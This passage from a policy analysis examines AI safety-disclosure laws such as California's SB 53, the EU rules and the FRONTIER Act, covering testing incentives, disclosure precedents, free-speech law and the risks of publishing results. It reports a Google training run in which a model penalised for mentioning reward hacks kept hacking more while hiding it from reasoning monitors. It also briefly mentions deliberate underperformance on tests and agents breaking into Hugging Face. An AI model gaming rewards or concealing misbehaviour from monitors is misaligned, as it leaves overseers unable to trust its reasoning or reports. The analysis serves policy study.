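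AI developers are more likely than this seller to test. They need to know whether a model will damage their own systems, and a company that avoided an obvious test could look negligent in court. Customers also demand some results. The disincentive to test is probably strongest for dangers that customers care little about, such as help with biological weapons. A bad result on such a danger may not lower the price, but it can require the developer to add safeguards or delay the launch, which is also expensive.

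### Who decides which tests to run

The disincentive disappears if the law requires the test as well as the disclosure. The seller in the example would then have to accept 81. The EU requires both testing and disclosure in principle, and California does so less directly, by holding a large developer to the assessments in its own framework. Under either system, a large developer that did no safety testing would be taking a serious legal risk.

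But a developer also chooses how many tests to run, how hard to make them, and how much effort to put into elicitation. Suppose it has run every test its framework requires and is considering one more, which costs 1 and has a 30% chance of bad news. If it would have to disclose the result, and nobody would notice if it skipped the test, it again gets 82 by skipping it and 81 by running it.

Both systems leave most of these choices to the developer. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) concluded that when sellers choose what information to provide, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market. It also found that a planner could make the market better informed and reduce wasteful testing by raising the standard for a pass. An AI developer's report that a model "did not reach the threshold" is much like a pass, but under SB 53 the developer sets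 the threshold, and California cannot raise it.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found gaps that this reasoning would predict. None of the nine companies it graded had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model the index assessed. These trials compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model's help, so they give more direct evidence than a multiple-choice test. The expert reviewers also found that companies' risk thresholds are rarely quantitative. However, a company could skip human trials just because they are slow and expensive.

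Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* raises a related concern that developers will produce data that satisfies SB 53 without improving anyone's understanding of the risks. Its example is the quarterly summaries on internal use, which are due even when nothing has changed. The foundation generally favors light regulation and supports the act's approach, so its criticism does not come from wanting a stricter bill.

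The EU comes closer to solving the problem because the AI Office can test a model itself. Avoiding a test only helps a developer if nobody else runs it. If officials might run it soon, the developer has good reason to run it first and fix any problems it finds. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026, so it is too early to know whether developers are responding this way.

### Toxic chemicals and heart surgery

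Supporters of disclosure laws often cite the US Toxics Release Inventory. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. Each year, manufacturing plants above a certain size must report how many pounds of each listed chemical they release, and the government publishes the figures. The law originally set no new limits on releases.

The first figures from the US Toxics Release Inventory came out in June 1989, and James Hamilton found that the companies they covered lost an average of about $4 million in stock market value that day. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by nearly half over roughly a decade. It probably helped that companies had to report on the same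 list of chemicals in the same units, because any newspaper could then name the biggest polluters in its area.

Reported releases can differ from actual releases, though, because the law lets plants estimate their releases and does not require new measurements. Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with readings from government air monitors and found that large reported drops did not always appear in the readings. Plants also do not have to report a chemical if they use less than a threshold amount. Lori Bennear estimated that up to 40% of the apparent decline in Massachusetts could have come from plants that dropped below a threshold and stopped reporting. AI laws also have thresholds, based on computing power and revenue.

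The inventory also addresses the disincentive to test. A plant that has never measured its emissions must still submit a number, so it cannot avoid reporting a bad figure by not measuring. However, it may estimate in its own favor.

Report cards for heart surgeons are the best-known warning about disclosure. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for bypass surgery by hospital and surgeon, adjusted for how ill the patients were. New York's adjusted death rate fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992, according to a study led by Edward Hannan, which looked like a success.

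But the adjustment relied on hospital records, and a surgeon can often see that a patient is frailer than the records suggest. Surgeons could therefore improve their figures by turning such patients away. David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite tested for this in *Is More Information Better?* (2003). They used Medicare records of elderly patients from 1987 to 1994 to compare the two states with others that had no report cards. They followed everyone who had a heart attack, not only surgical patients, so patients whom surgeons avoided stayed in the data.

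After the report cards appeared, bypass operations shifted toward healthier patients. Hospitals spent more, and sicker patients did worse. Dranove and his colleagues found one benefit, better matching of patients to hospitals, but concluded that the cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run. Their data end in 1994, so they do not show whether the harm lasted.

Just as a hospital can improve its reported results by choosing its patients, an AI developer can pick tests on which its model does well or train the model on tasks that resemble the published tests. The Los Angeles restaurant grades raised the same suspicion, since inspection scores can rise without kitchens getting cleaner. In each case, researchers needed evidence that the reporting party did not control, such as air monitor readings or the records of all heart-attack patients. For AI, the closest equivalents are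 outside tests and a count of serious incidents in real use.

### AI reporting before and after the laws

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the longest-running measure of AI companies' openness, fell shortly before SB 53 took effect. The index scores developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores of 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's score fell by 14 points, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by 37.

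Part of this swing comes from changes in the index. In 2024 its researchers began asking companies to submit reports, which let companies earn points for information they published specifically for the index. In 2025 the researchers added new companies, including xAI, which scored only 14. They also made several indicators stricter, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). A company could therefore have lost points while disclosing as much as before.

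The index also measures much more than safety. Only ten of the 2025 indicators concern a model's risks and the measures that reduce them, while 34 concern inputs such as training data and computing power. Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to disclose risk evaluations, but seldom in enough detail for an outsider to repeat them. The researchers finalized the scores before October 2025, so the index is a useful baseline for later years but provides almost no evidence of the laws' effect.

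Individual companies' documents cover a longer period. Google's have changed the most:

| Date | Google's document | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, about three weeks late | Voluntary commitments only |
| November 2025 | Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), a separate report on severe risks | EU duties in force but not yet enforceable; SB 53 signed |
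| October 2026 | Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), more than 90 pages | SB 53 in force; EU duties enforceable |

The 2026 report has sections on elicitation, on outside testing for each of three kinds of misuse, and on whether the model might deliberately underperform on a biology test. Its title is also close to the EU Code's term, "Safety and Security Model Report". The Code probably influenced the report. But Google was already publishing more by November 2025, before anyone could enforce either law, and it had more to report in 2026 because its models had become more dangerous.

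Grok 4.6 is less clear evidence than it first appears that the laws forced xAI to publish. Campsie and colleagues call its August 2026 card the first extensive one for any Grok model, but xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) had reported evaluations and safeguards a year earlier. That card is dated August 20, 2025, about six weeks after Grok 4's launch and less than three weeks after the EU duties began to apply, and it mentions that the model was available in the EU. The timing of both cards fits a legal explanation, but it also fits others, such as pressure from critics and business customers.

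Companies used to have more freedom to decide that a model did not need a safety report. Fortune reported in April 2025 that OpenAI would not publish one for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model", although OpenAI was promoting it as more capable than GPT-4o. SB 53's threshold is based on computing power, so a developer can no longer exempt a model just by saying it is not a frontier model.

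The July 2026 index from the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. It also found that all of them except xAI weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models became too dangerous, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors did.

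Both changes make sense under SB 53, which requires developers to have a framework covering ten subjects but gives them a reason to promise little in it. However, the companies cite competition as their reason, which could explain the weaker pledges even without a law. The institute also had to rely mostly on what companies chose to publish.

Headlines focused on AI companies' retreat from their safety pledges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a voluntary system eroding before governments had a durable replacement, and WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) had the same focus.

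### Safety claims in five launches

The fifth premise also predicts that safety will become more prominent in launch announcements. The main claims companies made for several models launched after SB 53 took effect provide a rough check. Campsie and colleagues quote the claims from one busy week in September 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon adds two more, because Google announced it on September 30 and released it widely on October 13. Each comes from the headline or summary of a post by Kavukcuoglu (2026), and both posts have the main title *Gemini 4 Argon*.

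| Launch | Main claim | About safety? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | "most advanced models for coding and knowledge work" | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | "most aligned model" | Yes |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 | A joke about having overtaken Gemini | No |
| Gemini 4 Argon, first announcement | Coding, office work and cyber defense | No |
| Gemini 4 Argon, general release | "Built to solve your hardest problems" | No |

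One of the five claims concerns safety, and even that depends on which of OpenAI's lines one picks, since the company also promoted Astra as a move into "the AGI era". Argon's use in cyber defense is not evidence that the model itself is safe. Google published a separate post about safety, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), two hours after the release post.

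Five claims are far too few to measure a trend, and some come from social media posts that Campsie and colleagues chose because they were boastful. There is also no proper comparison from before the laws. Safety claims at launch predate SB 53. Anthropic called Claude Sonnet 4.5 its "most aligned frontier model yet" in September 2025, three months before the law took effect. The count does show that a company could still launch a leading model in autumn 2026 without putting safety in its main claim.

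### Why the laws' effect is hard to isolate

The study of heart surgeons could compare New York and Pennsylvania with states that had no report cards. There is no such comparison for AI, because the leading developers sell the same models in California, the EU and nearly everywhere else, and publish the same model card for all these places. Companies that signed the EU Code scored slightly higher on the 2025 transparency index, but companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

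Comparing reports from before and after the laws took effect does not help much in judging whether the laws changed them, because companies knew what was coming and could change their reports months in advance. Much of what the laws require was also existing practice. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a draft of the Code's safety chapter with what companies had already published, and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures. These passages do not prove that the companies did what they described, but similar wording in a 2026 report cannot simply be credited to the law.

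Over the same period, models became much better at hacking, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the companies faced lawsuits and more questions from governments. Any of these could lead a developer to write a longer safety report. There are also so few developers that one company's change of policy can look like a trend.

A better study could compare the reporting of test results that the laws cover with the reporting of those they leave out. SB 53 covers tests for catastrophic risks but usually not prompt injection. Researchers could use one checklist to grade how well each developer reports both kinds of result in cards from before and after 2026. If only the reporting of catastrophic risks improved, the law would be a likely cause. If both improved equally, something else probably caused the change. Reed and colleagues' grades for three reports from spring 2025 would be a good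 starting point for the biology and chemistry tests.

### When admitting a problem is what gets punished

Google's report on Argon gives a clear example of how reporting can improve while conduct gets worse. In reward hacking, a model in training gets a high score by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task properly, and it often mentions the shortcut in its written reasoning. In one small training run, Google accidentally penalized the model for what it wrote in its reasoning as well as for what it did.

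Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from a training run with a penalty on the model's reasoning. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in that reasoning, while features of the model's solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

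If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the signs of them, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Hacks mentioned in the model's reasoning fell from about 89 to 80, while unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, so someone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought that training was going well.

This was a single run that Google did not use for any product. Training also adjusts a model toward whatever earns a higher score, whereas a company's managers can decide to be honest even when it hurts them, and its employees can report them if they are not. But the incentive is similar. A developer that tests thoroughly and publishes a bad result may face alarming headlines and a lawsuit and have to add safeguards, while one that ran an easier test on an equally dangerous model may avoid all of these.

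Google says its response is to avoid penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning, so that the reasoning stays informative. A regulator cannot always do the same with developers' reports, because it sometimes has to act on them. But it could punish hiding a result or avoiding an obvious test much more severely than reporting a bad result. It would also need evidence from outside the reports, as Google had to examine the model's solutions to discover that the hacking had increased.

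## Legal and security limits on prescribing a public format

A law could make safety results as visible as capability scores by requiring developers to publish the two side by side in every launch announcement. It could also name the tests and fix the units, and the format could resemble the six-row panel suggested earlier for GPT-6 Astra. No current law requires this much. An American version would have to survive a free-speech challenge, and if a state passed it, Congress could override it. Its drafters would also have to decide which results are too dangerous or too commercially sensitive to publish.

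### How courts judge compelled disclosure

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people and companies speak, as well as its power to silence them. A disclosure law's chances depend heavily on which of three tests a court applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain them in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*:

| Test | When courts apply it | What the government must show |
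|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what someone says | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws pass |
| Central Hudson | Commercial speech, such as advertising | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| Zauderer | Commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" | The law is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most laws pass |

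The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). A lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose that they might still owe court costs. Requiring a safety score next to a capability score looks similar, since it would also add a relevant fact that the launch announcement left out.

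*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) made the lenient test harder to rely on. California had required licensed pregnancy centers, many of which opposed abortion, to tell patients about state-funded services that included abortion. The Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". It also ruled against a separate notice for unlicensed centers, partly because the notice would have drowned out their own message. For example, a billboard saying "Choose Life" would have needed a 29-word notice in as many as 13 languages.

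Lower courts have applied this unevenly. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld a city rule requiring phone shops to tell customers about radiation guidelines. But courts have since rejected cancer warnings about glyphosate, a weedkiller, and acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked food, because scientists disagreed about the risk. Experts also disagree about many AI risks. Some judges and businesses would limit Zauderer to rules that correct misleading advertising, though this is a minority view.

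### The ruling on content-moderation reports

A 2022 California law, AB 587, required large social media companies to report to the state twice a year on how they moderated content. They had to say whether and how their terms of service defined six categories, such as hate speech and disinformation, and how many posts they flagged in each. X Corp., which owns the platform X, sued. The trial court sided with California under Zauderer, reasoning that companies only had to describe policies they already had.

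The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (September 2024). Judge Milan Smith wrote that the reports were not commercial speech, because they were not advertisements and did not propose a transaction, and the company had no economic reason to make them. A company's terms of service might be commercial speech, but its opinions about those terms and its reasons for them "are different in character and kind". The court therefore applied strict scrutiny and found that the reporting rules on the six categories probably failed it, because California could have informed consumers in less intrusive ways, perhaps by requiring a sample of removed posts without an explanation.

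The court also rejected the idea that a disclosure is commercial whenever it might help a consumer choose. It pointed out that this reasoning would let a state make a company reveal its managers' political affiliations. The court did not decide whether California could require companies to describe how they enforce their terms under a law that didn't mention contested categories.

The ruling may be harder to confine to politics because the Ninth Circuit also blocked a California online safety law that required companies to report on the risks their products posed to children. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that the court applied strict scrutiny because companies had to "opine on" children's exposure to harmful content. SB 53 also requires summaries of risk assessments, so a developer challenging it would probably cite this case. California could reply that the children's law made companies judge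 other people's speech, while SB 53 concerns weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

### A score, a rating and an opinion

These cases suggest that a state's chances depend on what it makes the developer publish:

| Sample mandate | What it might say | Closest precedent | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | "Attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time within 15 attempts" | The phone warning | Probably lawful |
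| Risk rating | "Hacking risk: Critical" | The phone warning or the glyphosate warning, depending on who sets the rating | Uncertain |
| Developer's opinion | "We consider this model safe to release because..." | *X Corp. v. Bonta* | Probably unlawful |

The score is the easiest to defend because it is a measured fact about a product. A developer could still argue that the state had chosen a misleading test. OpenAI, for example, might object to a rule requiring it to print Astra's raw biology score instead of the higher one it prefers. The state could reduce this problem by letting developers add a sentence of explanation.

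A requirement to publish a rating is harder to defend in court if the state writes the scale. A developer that had to call its model "Critical" against its own judgment would be in much the same position as a glyphosate maker told to warn about cancer. It would be legally safer to make developers repeat a rating they had already given. Whether or not OpenAI was right to rate Astra Critical for hacking, it is a fact that it did. *X Corp. v. Bonta* weakens this argument, because the court held that a belief does not become commercial speech just because a company has written it into a policy. But that case involved the definition of hate speech, which is much more political than a model's hacking ability. The bigger drawback is that ratings would be harder to compare, since each developer would use its own scale.

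A requirement to publish opinions is the hardest to defend legally, and opinions are the least useful disclosure for a buyer comparing models. If an American state made developers publish the kind of justification they give the EU AI Office, the law would probably face strict scrutiny.

A court is more likely to treat a disclosure as commercial speech if it appears in a launch announcement, which promotes a particular product for profit, than if it appears in a separate report. But a required notice can take up too much of the company's own message. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit blocked a San Francisco rule requiring health warnings to fill 20% of some soft-drink advertisements, because the evidence suggested that warnings half that size would work. Six rows in an announcement as long as Astra's would be a modest burden, but requiring "Critical" beside the model's name in every social media post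 would be legally riskier.

A state could prevent much of this dispute by requiring developers to disclose results only when they make a safety claim. A company that called its model the "most aligned" would have to print the results of specified tests next to the claim. Even judges who would limit Zauderer to misleading advertising might accept this requirement. However, a developer could avoid the rule by not mentioning safety.

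### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

The most important pending case is xAI's suit to block AB 2013, filed around the time the California law took effect in January 2026. The law requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data they used to train a generative AI system. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the data's sources and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information.

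Judge Jesus Bernal refused on March 4 to suspend California's AI training disclosure law. According to extracts from his ruling in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he considered the required summaries commercial speech because they help people compare models. He was inclined to see them as factual and uncontroversial, but he applied the stricter Central Hudson test because the Supreme Court has rarely used Zauderer outside misleading advertising. He concluded that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning but had not shown that it was likely to.

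Part of the ruling supports prescribing a format. xAI argued that "high-level summary" was too vague to follow, but Bernal found this unpersuasive, largely because the law lists what a summary must include. A law that specified tests and units would be even clearer.

Under Central Hudson, a state may also need evidence that people can use the information it requires companies to publish. Bernal left open the possibility that xAI could later show the data summaries do little to help consumers make decisions. Companies could challenge required safety disclosures on similar grounds if the disclosures appear only in a long system card. A short table near the price would be easier to defend as useful to buyers, but it would intrude more on the company's message.

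xAI, now called SpaceXAI, asked the Ninth Circuit on November 18 to reverse Bernal's decision. The court had not ruled by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling could nullify other transparency laws. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which litigates for free speech, has taken California's side on the speech claim. In *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, the institute argues that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate, useful information about commercial products.

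The appeal is about a preliminary order, so the court could rule narrowly. If it held that data summaries are not commercial speech, SB 53's transparency reports would be immediately vulnerable to legal challenge. If it applied Zauderer, a law requiring test scores would look fairly safe.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

A state law that survived a free-speech challenge could still be preempted, because valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Preemption generally requires an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorized. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*). Republican lawmakers were trying again by November, according to Quinlan (2025) in *GOP lawmakers try again to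 preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, but that attempt also failed.

President Trump then issued an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (December 11, 2025), that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that may unconstitutionally compel developers to disclose information, and to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. It also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.

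None of this had displaced SB 53 by the end of November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the main federal moves as an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, "none of them a statute". In the proposed statement, issued in July, the Federal Trade Commission suggested that federal law could preempt a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

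Legal pressure can change state laws even without a ruling. After xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, the state replaced it in May with a law based on notices. EPIC said the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements.

The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on an early version in June. The bill went to House committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It would prohibit states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning outside auditing, incident reporting, and transparency about catastrophic risk. The July *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan also names existing laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets.

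As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let a new Commerce Department official set the "approaches, formats, and procedures" for developers' published reports. No California agency has this power. The official could plausibly use it to require common units and test conditions, though a developer might argue that power over formats does not extend to the choice of tests.

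These powers would not cover launch announcements. The bill's ban on false statements covers only the transparency report, so it is also narrower than SB 53's. General consumer-protection laws would remain in force, so a state could still sue over a deceptive advertisement. A state might also require disclosure of prompt injection rates, because most such attacks fall outside the bill's definition of catastrophic risk.

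In November Trahan proposed a different approach, which she calls "floor preemption". The federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Democrats will control the House from January 2027, so this version may have a better chance there. If it became law, courts or officials would have to decide whether a state's rule on test conditions, for example, was more protective than the federal one or just different.

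### What the federal testing framework keeps private

The federal government has its own access to models before release. An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which developers can grant this access. GovCIO Media's *White House Order Creates Voluntary AI Framework for Developers* reports that the review period fell from a proposed 90 days to 30. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, also has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS.

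The government may therefore be able to compare five leading developers' models under similar conditions, but the public cannot see how. The Information (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration was refusing in early November to release information about the framework. Without that information, outsiders cannot judge whether the tests are sound or know what result would lead officials to object to a model's release.

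The government can also act on what it knows. On June 12 it used export controls to block non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which became available again on July 1. A buyer who had built a product on either model would have had good reason to want to see the evidence behind that decision.

### When a published result helps the wrong people

A public comparison of models can help someone who wants to misuse one. Suppose attempts to get past the safeguards of four models succeed 2%, 5%, 13% and 40% of the time. An attacker who picks a model at random has a 15% chance of success. With a public table, any attacker can choose the weakest model and raise that chance to 40%.

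The table also puts pressure on that model's developer. If the developer cuts the rate to 10%, the attackers' best remaining option is the 13% model, so they do slightly worse than when they were guessing. Whether the table helps attackers therefore depends on whether they act before the developer does. Security researchers face the same problem with software flaws, and they usually give the company time to fix a flaw before they publish it. A disclosure law could similarly allow a short delay for serious weaknesses.

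Attackers can also find a weak safeguard by trying several models themselves. In biology, however, a novice cannot easily tell good laboratory advice from bad. If a published score shows that one model outperforms experts, the novice learns which advice to trust. The danger is greatest for models whose weights anyone can download, since users can remove the safeguards. For other models, a score measured with safeguards off is less useful to a criminal who cannot turn them off.

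Publishing the test questions may also lead developers to train on them, deliberately or by accident. If a model could answer half of the questions on its own but has memorized the answers to a random half, it will score about 75% instead of 50%. On a test of dangerous ability, this would make the model look more dangerous than it is. On a test of behavior, the error would be more worrying, because a developer could train the model to behave well in the published scenarios without making it safer elsewhere.

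### The trade-secret objection

Developers can also object that disclosure gives competitors valuable information. xAI made this argument against AB 2013 under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes xAI's claim that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets. Bernal accepted that datasets could hypothetically be trade secrets but found that xAI had not identified its own specifically enough, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*.

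The secrecy objection is weaker for most safety scores. Any customer can measure how often prompt injection succeeds against a public model, so the rate is hardly a secret. Developers have a better case for withholding the prompts, tools and extra training they use in elicitation, because these may also reveal how to make a model more useful.

*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticides, suggests that a state should give developers clear notice of disclosure rules. The Supreme Court held that a company had no claim to compensation when the government disclosed safety data that the company had submitted knowing the law allowed disclosure. A developer that released a model after a disclosure law took effect would be in a somewhat similar position. SB 53 largely avoids the question of compensation by allowing redactions for trade secrets, and EU law keeps the AI Office's reports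 confidential.

### Publishing less without publishing nothing

These objections apply to some details much more than others, so a law could treat them differently:

| Information | Main objection | What the public could see | What a regulator could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection rate | Attackers choose the weakest model | The exact rate, after time for a fix | Successful attacks |
| Dangerous biological ability | Misusers learn which model to trust | A range, such as 40–60% | The exact score and the model's answers |
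| Test questions | Developers train on them | The topic and one harmless example | All the questions |
| Elicitation methods | Competitors copy them | Number of attempts and type of tools | Full prompts and training details |

Publishing a score without the questions solves most of the contamination problem if someone trustworthy keeps the questions secret. Keeping them secret is harder if the developer runs the test itself, because the questions then have to pass through its computers. An outside evaluator could run the test instead, or the regulator could replace some of the questions every year.

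Reporting scores as ranges hides small differences, which would help a misuser but are often due to chance. However, scores of 59% and 61% would fall in different ranges if the boundary were 60%, and a developer might aim for just below a boundary, as Chilean food companies did with sugar. A label such as "high danger" reveals less than a number but sounds more like an opinion, so requiring it is harder to defend against a free-speech challenge in court. A numerical range with no adjective would avoid most of that problem.

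A regulator could receive the details that are unsafe to publish. The FRONTIER Act would require a developer that redacts a report to send the government an unredacted copy, while SB 53 only requires the developer to keep the redacted information. Sending a report to the government does not by itself make a mandate lawful, since X Corp. had to send its reports to California's Attorney General. Those reports were also public, however, and a confidential report of test results would be easier to defend than a public statement of opinion.

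A state could also buy access to the models, run its own tests and publish a comparison. This would not compel speech from developers, and it would test every model the same way. But it would not put the results in launch announcements, and the state would need the developer's help to switch off a model's safeguards.
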